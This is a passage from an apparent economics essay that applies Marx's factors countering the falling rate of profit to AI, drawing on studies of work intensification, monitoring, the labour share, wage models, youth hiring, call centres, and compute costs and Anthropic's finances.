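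*AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (Ranganathan and Ye, 2026) gives the closest account of how AI leads people to work longer and harder. Ye spent eight months in 2025 observing a 200-person US technology company and interviewed more than 40 employees. In an interview with Counts, of the University of California, Berkeley, Ye describes employees who took on work that colleagues used to do or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening, and kept several AI tasks running while they wrote documents or sat in meetings. Often no manager had asked them to. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recognises the pattern from his own work and calls the productivity gain exhausting.

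An employee who supervises several AI agents resembles Marx's labourer who minds more machines. The employer pays for the compute each agent uses, so c rises along with the worker's output. If the company then needs fewer people, the result moves towards the last row of the table. The study is convincing evidence of how AI can intensify work, but it covers one firm in an industry that adopts new software readily and has no comparison group, so it cannot show how often this happens.

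Surveys suggest the pattern is fairly common. In Denmark, 85% of chatbot users put the time they saved into other tasks, and between 8% and 17% had new tasks because of AI, such as checking its output. EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (2026) describes an October 2026 poll of 1,068 US computer workers. In it, 46% of AI users said they had to handle more work after they started using AI, but only 26% said they filled the time they saved with extra tasks. Hubstaff, which sells time-tracking software, commissioned the poll.

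ActivTrak's often-quoted result on work after AI adoption is probably too strong. Its *2026 State of the Workplace* (2026) compares 10,584 employees over the 180 days before and after they adopted AI, and reports that time spent on email rose by 104% and on chat by 145%. Fortune (2026) gives a range of 27% to 346% across all categories. If the categories covered the whole working day, a 7.6-hour day would have grown to at least 9.7 hours, longer than ActivTrak later measured for any group of AI users. Some of the increase must therefore have another source. Employees may have moved to computer-heavy roles when they adopted AI, or the software may have captured more of their work afterwards.

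AI does make some individual tasks easier. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (2025), a study of 22 software developers, AI suggestions and chat each lowered the workload developers felt on assigned tasks, but using both together did not. In their everyday jobs, the same developers rated the tasks they did with AI as more demanding than those they did without it, though they may have turned to AI for the harder tasks.

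People keep the time they save at home. In browsing data from more than 200,000 US households, ChatGPT users did online chores such as travel planning 76% to 176% more efficiently and spent the spare time on leisure (Stanford, 2026). At work, keeping the time depends largely on whether an employer can notice it and fill it. The Korean workers have kept theirs for now, but software that records activity minute by minute would make that harder.

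### Monitoring and pacing

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign tasks, rate performance or decide on rewards and penalties. Economic theory predicts that better monitoring lengthens working hours, because an employer who can see effort more clearly can tie pay to it more closely.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on 65 occupations that people can do from home. When the pandemic sent these workers home in 2020, monitoring software spread quickly, and it suited some occupations better than others. Workers in occupations more exposed to AI monitoring ended up working about 2.2 hours a week more than those in less exposed ones. The increase was associated with software that directs or evaluates work. The estimate for software that disciplines workers was also positive but not statistically significant.

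Self-employed people, who have no employer to monitor them, showed no increase, which makes it less likely that working from home alone explains the result. However, the study measured exposure using a GPT model's judgement of how well monitoring would suit each occupation, rather than actual use, so it does not establish that any particular employer installed the software. Employee reviews on Glassdoor offer some support. Complaints about surveillance were about 9% more common in the more exposed occupations, although they were rare everywhere.

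Most of this technology, such as computer vision and the logging of keystrokes or locations, is also older than today's language models. Language models could extend monitoring to things that were hard to measure before, such as the quality of a report or a phone call. If they do, office staff may end up like factory workers who have to keep pace with a machine.

Long hours at AI companies would benefit the developers more directly. A frontier developer that pays its researchers a fixed salary doesn't pay more when they work extra evenings, and reaching a new capability first can bring the temporary extra profit that Marx attributed to the first user of an invention. None of these studies measures hours at frontier developers. Jiang and colleagues deliberately exclude the technology sector, and Ye observed a company that uses AI tools rather than a frontier developer. Any gain from longer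 hours is probably small next to what the developers earn from customers, because they employ few people relative to the capital they use.

### The labour share as a measure of exploitation

The studies of hours cover particular groups of workers. The labour share covers the whole business economy, and it converts into a rough rate of exploitation if one treats all income that does not go to workers as surplus value:

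s/v = (1 − labour share) ÷ labour share

The labour share in US businesses outside farming fell from 66.2% in the last quarter of 1960 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*) to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). By the formula, the rate of exploitation rose from 0.51 to 0.89. The average worker would have earned a day's wage in 5.3 hours of an eight-hour day in 1960 and in 4.2 hours in 2026.

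The conversion is imperfect because output in this series is gross, so the share that does not go to workers includes wear on equipment, which Marx counts as constant capital. If wear took 10% of output in 1960 and 15% in 2026, to pick plausible numbers, the rate of exploitation would have risen from 0.36 to 0.61. Both rates are much lower than the unadjusted ones, but the proportional rise is nearly as large. Chief executives' pay makes the rate look too low instead, because the series counts it as labour income and Marx would have counted at least some of it as surplus.

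Statisticians must also decide how much of a self-employed person's income is wages and how much is profit. In a November 2026 speech, Michael Barr of the US Federal Reserve said that changes in how income is assigned explain part of the fall in labor's share, but that a downward trend remains after adjustments (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026).

A more serious problem is that the labour share does not show how employers raised exploitation. It falls if people work unpaid evenings, but also if wages lag behind productivity or firms with little competition raise their prices. Paid overtime may not change it at all. In the third row of the table, the working day grows by a quarter and the rate of profit rises, but s/v stays at 100%.

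The level varies between series, so the direction of change is more informative. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. That puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. Converted in the same way, this share gives a rate of exploitation of about 1.02. The series leaves out what the self-employed earn from their own labour, and it divides by the income of the whole economy, including the rent that the national accounts attribute to people who live in their own homes.

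AI cannot have caused most of the fall in workers’ share of income. Barr dates the start of the decline to 2001, and Phillips's chart shows the share mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010. At least nine of the 13 percentage points lost since 1960 were therefore gone long before ChatGPT existed. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, makes the same argument about recent profits in Roytburg (2026), *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*. He attributes the productivity gains behind those profits to a decade of ordinary automation, cost-cutting and capital spending. In his view, AI has so far added only further concentration among firms.

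The last year or so is harder to judge. Barr said the decline sped up after the pandemic and has been especially steep over the past year, when AI use was spreading quickly. He listed three explanations from the research: technology that reduces the demand for workers, industries with fewer competing companies, and weaker bargaining power. AI could contribute to each of them. But Daco also points to inflation driven by oil prices, which left real pay flat or slightly lower. In the second quarter of 2026, output grew by 1.7% on 0.3% more hours, so most of the growth came from output per hour and very little from longer days. Official hours may miss some unpaid work, but hardly enough to reverse that.

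### Who gains from the extra work

AI has probably led to longer hours or harder work in some workplaces, and the effect is clearer for harder work. The employers who use AI gain first. Jiang and colleagues found that an extra weekly hour per employee was associated with a return on assets about 0.26 percentage points higher at US public companies, where the average return was 5.4%. But they predicted those hours from the companies' exposure to AI, so the estimate cannot separate the benefit of longer hours from AI's other benefits.

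Employers do not always keep the gain. Jiang and colleagues found that hours rose most where workers had little bargaining power and, less consistently, where firms faced strong competition for customers. They interpret the second pattern as a sign that competing firms pass the benefit on to customers through lower prices and better service, leaving little to share with staff. Wages also rose with the kind of AI exposure that makes workers more productive, so some of the extra hours came with extra pay. Frontier developers share in these gains only through what they charge for their models.

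Longer hours and closer monitoring give employers more control over their staff, but they are a poor basis for concentrated power because the profits are spread over many thousands of companies, most of which compete with each other. The gain may also wear off. Ye warns that extra effort soon becomes the expected standard, and that constant switching between tasks and too little rest can impair judgement and increase errors.

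Even if workers never tired, longer hours would do less to restore the rate of profit as AI takes over more work. To raise the example economy's rate of profit from 10% back to 20% through longer hours alone, the remaining workers would have to work 12 hours a day for the same wage. If AI then halved the wage bill again, to 5, and employers spent the savings on machines, those still employed would have to work 20 hours a day to keep the rate at 20%.

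## Second and fourth factors: lower wages and a surplus of workers

Marx listed low wages and a surplus of workers separately, but low wages depend largely on the surplus. Employers can pay less than the usual wage only if somebody will accept it, and people who have lost their jobs to machines often will. People who still have jobs find it harder to ask for higher pay, since others are waiting to take their place.

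In the example economy after AI, workers add 20 of value and receive 10. If employers pay them 8 for the same work, surplus value rises to 12 and the rate of profit rises from 10% to 12.2% (12 on a capital of 98). Even if employers paid nothing, the rate would reach only 22.2%. If AI then took over half of the remaining work and employers spent the savings on machines, the rate with unpaid workers would be 10.5%.

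Marx's second factor covers only wages that fall further than the prices of necessities such as food and clothes. If wages only follow those prices down, workers live as they did before. If wages fall further, workers have to make up the difference from sources such as savings, a relative's income or public benefits. Employers find it hard to keep wages this low for long unless families or taxpayers in effect subsidise them.

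### What sets wages when AI can do the work

Once AI can do a job, the price of the AI becomes a ceiling on the wage. If an AI agent needs $5 of compute to do an hour's worth of bookkeeping, a bookkeeper who asks for $20 will lose the work. The ceiling drops when compute gets cheaper, but the price of compute also depends on its other uses. If drug companies would pay $30 for the same compute, its price rises to $30 and the bookkeeper's ceiling rises with it. The economist Pascual Restrepo generalizes this to an economy where AI can do all essential work. Wages there settle at the value of the compute needed to replace a person, while workers' share of income shrinks towards zero as the stock of compute grows.

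AI may raise pay for tasks that only people can do. Suppose a client pays $200 for a report that takes nine hours of drafting and one hour of checking. If AI does the drafting for almost nothing, the client would still pay up to $200 for the report, and all of it could go to the person who checks it. How much the checker actually earns depends on who else can check reports. If the former drafters can, they will compete for the one remaining hour of work and bring its price down. A surplus of workers can therefore lower pay even for work that AI cannot do.

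Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled in 2024 how automation and investment affect wages. In their model, wages can rise indefinitely if there are always harder tasks that AI cannot yet do. If AI can eventually do every task that people can, wages collapse. Wages can also fall earlier if automation outpaces investment and too many workers crowd into the remaining tasks.

The economist Phil Trammell argues in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, that even full automation need not lower wages. In most models, it greatly raises output and cuts the share that goes to workers. Wages are the product of the two, so they can rise or fall. In Trammell's formulas, K is capital, meaning equipment, including computers and robots, and L is labour. A and B measure the productivity of capital and labour respectively. The table applies four of these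 formulas with K = 100, L = 100 and B = 1, while A rises from 1 to 100. It sets the starting wage at 100 in every row.

| Assumption | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can replace people perfectly | AK + BL | 100 → 100 | 50% → 1% |
| AI can replace people, but they still add something to it | (√AK + √BL)² | 100 → 550 | 50% → 9% |
| AI can replace people perfectly, and land or energy is limited | √(AK + BL) | 100 → 14 | 25% → 0.5% |
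| Capital can work alone or alongside people | A(1 − z)K + (zK)^⅓(BL)^⅔ | 100 → 10 | 28% → 0.04% |

In the first row, an extra worker adds as much output as before however many robots there are, so the wage stays the same. Many people expect it to fall because a robot could do the job for the price of some electricity. Trammell replies that the electricity could then produce a great deal, so its owners could charge more for it. Adding robots is like adding people. If the stock of tools grows along with the number of workers, each worker is as productive as before. If it doesn't, because land or energy is limited, each additional robot makes every worker less productive, and the wage falls as in the third row.

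In the last row, wages fall in a different way. Here z is the share of capital that equips people. Investors move capital to wherever it earns more, so as machines become better at working alone, less and less of it goes to equipping people. The wage is proportional to B ÷ √A, so when A rises a hundredfold, B, workers' own productivity, has to rise tenfold to keep pay level.

Wages therefore rise if people still add something to what AI does and enough capital goes into equipping them. They fall if scarce resources limit output, or if capital earns more without people. Trammell considers the resource limit weak for now, because natural resources account for a small share of output today. That is reasonable for an economy like today's, but much less so for one with a hundred times as much effective capital. One commenter on the essay thinks wages could plausibly end up below subsistence.

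Theory also does not determine where wages would settle if AI became a perfect substitute for labour. Korinek and Suh calculated a low level by fitting a standard formula to today's economy, then raising the substitutability of capital for labour to its maximum while holding a second parameter constant. Trammell objects that one could just as well hold a different combination of parameters constant and get almost any answer.

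If one converts the labour share as before, the rate of exploitation rises in all four rows. In the second, it rises from 100% to about 1,000% even though wages grow more than fivefold. So AI could enrich owners without the lower wages of Marx's second factor.

### Milanovic's two-sector argument

Marx's fourth factor also raises profit through the labour-intensive trades that spring up when wages are low. Milanovic builds on this idea in *Artificial intelligence and future of capitalism*, a fuller version of his Jacobin essay. If AI automates one part of the economy, people may spend more on things that only humans can do or that humans do better, such as nursing, sport, fine cooking, coaching and bartending. This second part of the economy would use more labour than today's economy does and would keep the average rate of profit up.

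Suppose the mechanised sector is the example economy after AI, and the second sector spends 20 on constant capital and 30 on wages, with a rate of exploitation of 100%.

| Sector | c | v | s | Rate on its own | Profit at the common rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanised | 90 | 10 | 10 | 10% | 26.7 |
| Labour-intensive | 20 | 30 | 30 | 60% | 13.3 |
| Both | 110 | 40 | 40 | 26.7% | 40 |

Investors move capital from a sector that earns 10% to one that earns 60%, in this case care homes and restaurants, which multiply until their prices fall. Automated goods become scarcer and their prices rise. This continues until both sectors earn 26.7%, which is higher than the 20% that the economy earned before AI. The mechanised sector then makes a profit of 26.7, although its own workers produced a surplus of only 10.

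For Milanovic, this holds only if demand for human work grows along with automation. If AI takes over the whole economy, the rate of profit still tends towards zero. The size of the second sector, its wages and who runs it all matter a great deal.

| Second sector | c | v | s | Common rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 20 | 30 | 30 | 26.7% |
| Rehires only the workers whom AI displaced | 6.7 | 10 | 10 | 17.1% |
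| The same, at wages a fifth lower | 6.7 | 8 | 12 | 19.2% |
| As above, but workers keep two-thirds of the value they add | 20 | 40 | 20 | 18.8% |
| Half of it lies outside capitalist firms | 10 | 15 | 15 | 20% |

Even if every displaced worker finds a new job, as in the second row, the rate doesn't return to 20% unless the new sector hires more workers than AI displaced or pays them less. Marx's new trades rely on low pay, but Milanovic expects many of the new jobs to pay well. Thousands of teachers might lose their jobs while demand grows for people who can outperform the AI, who could bargain for a large part of the value they add. In the fourth row they do, and the rate is lower than before AI.

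The last row concerns who employs these workers. In Marx's theory, a teacher in a state school or a self-employed trainer produces no surplus value, because no capitalist hires them. Such workers do much of the nursing, teaching and coaching. If they made up half of the second sector, the rate would only return to its old level.

### Does the demand for human work last?

Cheaper automated goods free up money for other things. Suppose a household spends 80 on automated goods and 20 on human services, and the price of automated goods falls by 90%. If the household wants only twice as many of them as before, it spends 16, which leaves 84 for services. The second sector could become large this way. But the household may instead spend the money on automated products that do not exist yet, such as new drugs or forms of entertainment. Nobody has the data to say which effect would be larger.

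The premium on human work could also fade from one generation to the next as tastes change. A reader commenting on Milanovic's essay points out that people learned to value human performance when all performance was human. Children who grow up with AI-made writing and music may not notice much of a difference. This objection is speculative, but it matters for whether the gain lasts. It is probably weaker for care and sport than for writing, where the customer may never meet the author.

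Milanovic worries that without wages nobody could buy the automated output, so profits would vanish in mainstream economics as well as in Marx's. Another reader answers with Kalecki's identity, in which capitalists' own consumption adds to profits. Owners could buy the output themselves and also hire people as, for example, cooks or personal trainers. Such jobs resemble the luxury trades in Marx's fourth factor. This would preserve profits, but it would depend on a small group of rich customers.

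### Does profit equalise if AI is a monopoly?

Equal rates of profit depend on free movement of capital, which a monopoly on AI would prevent. Frontier developers who own 10 of the mechanised sector's capital earn 2.7 at the common rate. If a monopoly let them charge another 6 for their models, their rate would rise from 27% to 87%, and the rate for everyone else would drop to about 22%.

Barriers to entry in the human trades would have the opposite effect. Doctors and lawyers need licences, and a famous restaurant is hard to copy. Where outsiders cannot enter, prices do not fall and less of the surplus reaches the mechanised sector. Milanovic's mechanism therefore gives developers an ordinary return at most. Any return above that has to come from market power, which does not require a second sector.

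### Evidence on jobs

The most detailed evidence on whether AI is creating a surplus of workers comes from American payrolls. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a payroll company. It follows a fixed set of firms, which together had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up.

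Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026. It grew by about 4% in the most exposed group, so there is no sign of mass displacement. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

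This gap opened because firms hired far fewer young workers into exposed jobs, not because they dismissed people. Young workers left those jobs less often than before. Marx pictured machines throwing people out of work, but the surplus here consists of people who are never hired.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found some evidence that AI caused the gap, though they do not claim that it did. They used Anthropic's data on conversations with its Claude models to separate occupations where people hand tasks over to AI from those where they work on tasks with it. Youth employment fell in the first group. In the second, it did not fall consistently, and employment of workers over 40 rose slightly. Interest rates, remote work and the slump in technology hiring do not explain the pattern.

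Other results are reasons for caution. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, and some of the later decline only reversed that boom. But they were back at their earlier relative level by late 2022 and have since fallen about 17 points below it. Controlling for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation cuts the estimated decline in the most exposed group from 18 points to 9. Education may be a rival explanation, or it may be how AI has its effect, since language models are good at what colleges teach. The payroll sample also overrepresents large firms. Between 2022 and 2024, it shows a gap of 13 points between the most and least exposed groups, while the government's American Community Survey shows a gap of about 2 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

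Even if AI caused the whole gap, the surplus would be small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and a little over half of them were in the exposed groups, so the missing jobs amount to roughly 1% of the total.

France shows a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, compared hiring across more than 1,500 occupations, using administrative records from January 2019 to March 2026. A language model rated each occupation's exposure, meaning how well AI could do its tasks. Since November 2022, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 have fallen by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). The gap shrinks with age.

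Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* estimates that exposed occupations make about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year. The number of jobs lost is smaller, because fewer young people are leaving as well. Terminations of permanent contracts fell by 23% in the most exposed occupations and by 6% in the least exposed. If an occupation used to hire 100 young people a year and lose 100, it would now hire 72 and lose 77, and shrink by only five. Consistent with this, Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. It is hard to tell whether companies hire less because AI does the work or because fewer people leave and there are fewer posts to fill.

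Canada's decline in youth hiring looks less like an effect of AI. Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI was to blame, as MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reports, and Head Topics (2026) adds that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. The drop in those jobs doesn't settle much by itself, because hiring fell in the least exposed French occupations too. The more important comparison is whether hiring fell further in exposed jobs, as the American and French figures suggest it did in those countries.

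Firms that adopt AI often grow. Aghion, Bunel and colleagues found in *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* (2025) that French firms that adopted AI between 2017 and 2020 later increased both sales and employment, even in occupations that researchers had classed as replaceable. These firms used older kinds of AI, and they may have taken business from rivals that then shrank. Banque de France (2026) reports that, in a survey of euro-area firms, heavier users of AI in manufacturing and services tend to expect faster employment growth. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that studies cannot yet determine the overall effect, partly because few firms have gone far with AI.

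### Evidence on pay

If AI were already pushing wages down through a surplus of workers, pay should lag in the occupations where hiring has fallen, but so far it mostly hasn't. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay by age or exposure to AI. Real pay grew somewhat more slowly for people who stayed in the same exposed job, but the difference was small compared with the gap in employment and was not specific to young workers. Starting pay for young recruits showed no clear link to exposure.

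The European Central Bank's *AI and the US Labour Market* also describes the effect on total employment as muted so far, with growing evidence of harm to junior workers in exposed jobs. According to thenote.app's summary, *AI and the US labour market*, AI widened the gap in employment growth between high-risk and low-risk occupations from 2019 to 2025, but wages did not diverge. Danish records through 2024 also show no effect of chatbots on earnings.

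Wages may be slow to adjust, because employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff and can reduce costs less visibly by hiring fewer people. ADP's base-pay figures also leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in the well-paid occupations most exposed to AI. Two effects of AI may also cancel out. When AI takes over the easy parts of a job, the remaining work needs more expertise and pays better, as with the person who checks the report, but when it takes over the expert parts, more people can do the job and pay falls. In either case, the evidence supports Marx's fourth factor better than his second, since there are signs of a small surplus of young workers but few signs of lower wages.

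### Call centres

Call centres are the most likely place to find both effects at once, because language models can already answer many customers. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) estimates that worldwide headcount is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after 62 quarters without such a fall, and the latest drop was the steepest. The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs used to grow in step with other office work, but since ChatGPT appeared they have stalled or declined while other office work has kept growing.

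The figures for people who leave their jobs are the closest thing to direct evidence of lower pay. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, only 10.8% of those who change jobs move into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half go into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for lower pay. But turnover among call-centre staff has always been high, and without the same figures for earlier years it isn't clear how much of the loss of pay is new. Lower pay in the next job also does not mean pay below the cost of living.

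The Philippines, one of the largest centres of the trade, is still adding jobs. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) puts the country's outsourcing workforce at about 1.9 million in 2025, with revenue of $40 billion. Ayeng (2026), in *AI remains helpful to contact centers*, reports an industry association's count of 1.68 million full-time staff in contact centres and business processing, about 4% more than before. The association has an interest in good news, but even if its count is right, jobs could still be falling worldwide, because work may be moving from expensive countries to cheaper ones. AI may help it move. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, suggests in Fortune (2026) that labour is easier to trade across borders when AI handles the language. Even so, growth in the Philippines brings fewer jobs than it used to. Ammachchi (2026),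 in *The Philippine Paradox*, reports that revenue from exported services is still rising while employment growth is slowing.

Call-centre companies expect to gain from AI. Revelio Labs notes that TP, one of the largest operators, aims to save €150 to €170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts, and that the chief executive of TaskUs, a competitor, has said AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%. The companies may not keep these savings, because clients can ask for lower prices at the next contract or buy the AI themselves and stop using the call centre.

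### Who gains from cheap labour

Lower wages benefit every employer that pays them, including those that don't use AI. If former office staff compete for jobs in cafés, café owners gain. So the profit from a surplus of workers spreads even more widely than the profit from longer hours.

Cheap labour has a drawback for frontier developers, because wages limit what they can charge for AI. A firm that pays a clerk $40,000 a year will pay up to $40,000 for a system that does the same work. If a surplus of clerks lowers the salary to $30,000, the most the developer can charge falls by a quarter. Some firms will keep their clerks instead of buying the system, as the trades in Marx's fourth factor kept using hand labour. Developers do best when wages stay high and they can charge nearly as much as the replaced worker earned.

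This limit matters less as compute gets cheaper. If the clerk's work costs $500 in compute, a developer without competitors still makes a large profit at a price of $29,000, but competition would pass most of the difference between that price and the compute cost on to customers. Either way, the developer's profit doesn't depend mainly on how far wages have fallen.

Employers' gain could also reverse. Firms that stop hiring beginners will have fewer experienced workers in ten years, and AI has so far tended to help experienced workers rather than replace them. Their pay would then rise, unless AI can do their work by that time. If it can, there would be a surplus of experienced workers too, and they would lose the bargaining power, at work and in politics, that came from being hard to replace.

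## Third factor: cheaper machines and materials

Marx's third factor, unlike longer hours and lower wages, acts on the capital that replaces workers. As machines and materials become cheaper to make, the value of this constant capital grows more slowly than its quantity. According to *Capital Vol. III Part III*, in isolated cases the quantity can even grow while the value stays the same or falls.

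In the example economy after AI, 90 of the 100 advanced is spent on machines and materials. The table shows what happens if the same machines and materials become cheaper and nothing else changes.

| c | v | s | c/v | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10% |
| 60 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 14.3% |
| 40 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 20% |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 50% |

This factor can raise the rate of profit more than the previous ones can. If c falls to 40, the rate returns to its pre-AI level of 20%, and a further fall could push it above 22.2%, the most that employers could reach by paying no wages at all. But c has to keep falling as automation continues. If AI took over half of the remaining work, surplus value would drop to 5, and c would have to fall to 20 to keep the rate at 20%.

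Firms that already own machines lose when machines get cheaper. Suppose a firm paid 90 for equipment that a competitor can now buy for 60. The firm's machines run as well as before, but it has lost 30 of its capital, which equals three years' profit. It still earns 10% on what it paid, while the competitor earns 14.3%. Kliman's way of valuing equipment would give the 10% rate, and Basu and Wasner's would give 14.3%.

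Marx counted this loss in the value of existing capital as another check on the falling rate of profit, but noted that it can reduce total profit because less capital is left to earn it. An owner whose capital shrinks from 100 to 70 and who then earns an average rate of 12% makes 8.4 instead of 10.

### How quickly AI gets cheaper

For an AI developer, constant capital is mostly compute. Better algorithms, meaning more efficient ways of designing and training models, reduce the amount of compute that a given result takes. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated by how much. They placed 179 models on a single scale of ability, using their scores on 38 standard tests, and assumed that

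ability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. Models of different sizes within one family share the same algorithms, so comparing them gives k, which averaged 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a fixed ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year. At that rate, a training run that costs $600 million in compute this year would cost $100 million next year and $17 million the year after, even if chips did not improve.

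The sixfold figure is very uncertain because k comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models. The three families imply fourfold, fivefold and twentyfold savings each year, and the full range runs from no saving to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the twentyfold estimate but found no strong reason to exclude it.

Developers' own statements also suggest that algorithms matter a great deal. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and many took far fewer, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Our World in Data shows an estimate of about 9.4 × 10²⁶ for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The comparison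 is loose, since outsiders have tended to overestimate Anthropic's training compute and may have done the same for OpenAI's. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) also points out that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more than 10²⁶.

AI itself now contributes to these savings. The evaluator METR examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI helped with the research.

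Chips have improved more slowly than algorithms. According to *Data Insights*, from the research institute Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in early 2023, which is growth of about 1.6-fold a year. Dividing the growth in spending by the growth in computing power suggests that a unit of computing power gets roughly a third cheaper each year. This estimate is rough because the periods differ and the spending includes buildings and equipment unrelated to AI.

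The cost of running a model has fallen faster than the cost of raw computing power. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the raw computing power of the world's AI chips grew 2.6-fold in a year, while their capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. If the older chips performed as before, the new ones added 1.6 times the existing raw power and 3.6 times the existing capacity, so they could run about 2.25 times as many agents per unit of raw power as the old ones.

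### Why developers spend more anyway

The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes the same pattern in AI, where the cost of compute is falling rapidly but usage is growing faster, so total spending is rising. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. Its spending quadruples every year, and OpenAI's triples. If compute gets a third cheaper while a company's spending quadruples, the company ends up with six times as much compute.

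This fits Marx's claim that the value of constant capital still grows, but more slowly than its quantity. It also means c/v at a frontier developer can keep rising however cheap compute becomes. The third factor would raise the average rate of profit mainly through the many firms that use AI for a fixed amount of work, such as an insurer that processes the same number of claims each year.

Shortages can hold prices up while production costs fall. *Capital III, Chapter 14* (2015), a commentary on Marx's chapter, distinguishes a lasting change in the value of constant capital from the effects of supply and demand. During a boom, buyers bid the price of materials above their production cost, and the price may stay there for some time because producers first have to invest in new capacity.

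Memory chips may be getting more expensive. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, memory rose from 52% of the component costs of AI chips in early 2024 to 63% by May 2026. If the other components cost the same as before, spending on memory per chip rose by 57% and total component costs by 30%. Part of that increase may come from more memory on each chip rather than higher memory prices, and the share alone does not separate the two.

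The chipmaker can also keep the saving. Suppose a new chip does twice the work of the old one and costs the same to make. If the maker doubles the price, developers pay as much for each unit of work as before, and the maker keeps the whole gain. Developers can limit this by finding other suppliers. The compute deals in Anthropic's draft filing to go public included more than $160 billion for Google's AI chips (TPUs), which Anthropic would buy through Broadcom, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

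Higher electricity prices probably matter less to developers than higher chip prices. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Even if electricity made up the whole operating cost, doubling its price would add only $0.9 billion a year. Replacing the buildings and equipment every ten years would cost $3.8 billion a year, and the chips wear out or become obsolete much sooner.

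### Anthropic's compute bill

Anthropic's October 2026 filing shows how these trends affect one developer's accounts. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, 14 times the figure a year earlier. The company made an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion, a margin of 10%. Under standard accounting rules it lost $80 billion, but most of that was a non-cash change in the estimated value of notes that investors could convert into shares.

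In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic took in less than 70 cents in revenue for every dollar it spent on compute. By the second quarter of 2026 it took in $2.08, with revenue of $11.6 billion and compute costs of $5.6 billion. Cheaper compute can explain only part of the improvement. Anthropic may also have charged more for its models or left fewer of its chips idle, and neither counts as Marx's third factor.

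The ratio may since have fallen. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. Epoch AI estimates that compute and infrastructure cost nearly $10 billion, which implies about $1.70 of revenue for each dollar spent on them, though Epoch AI may count costs that Anthropic leaves out.

Anthropic has also promised to buy far more compute than it uses today. Tully counts seven contracts worth $630 billion, and Anthropic cannot cancel $441 billion (70%) of that. The draft filing put the total at up to $750 billion, but Parekh's breakdown of it includes up to $150 billion of deals still under negotiation. The commitments in the final version equal more than nine years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Williams concludes that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to cover them, and notes that growth slowed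 from almost 150% in the second quarter to 45% in the third.

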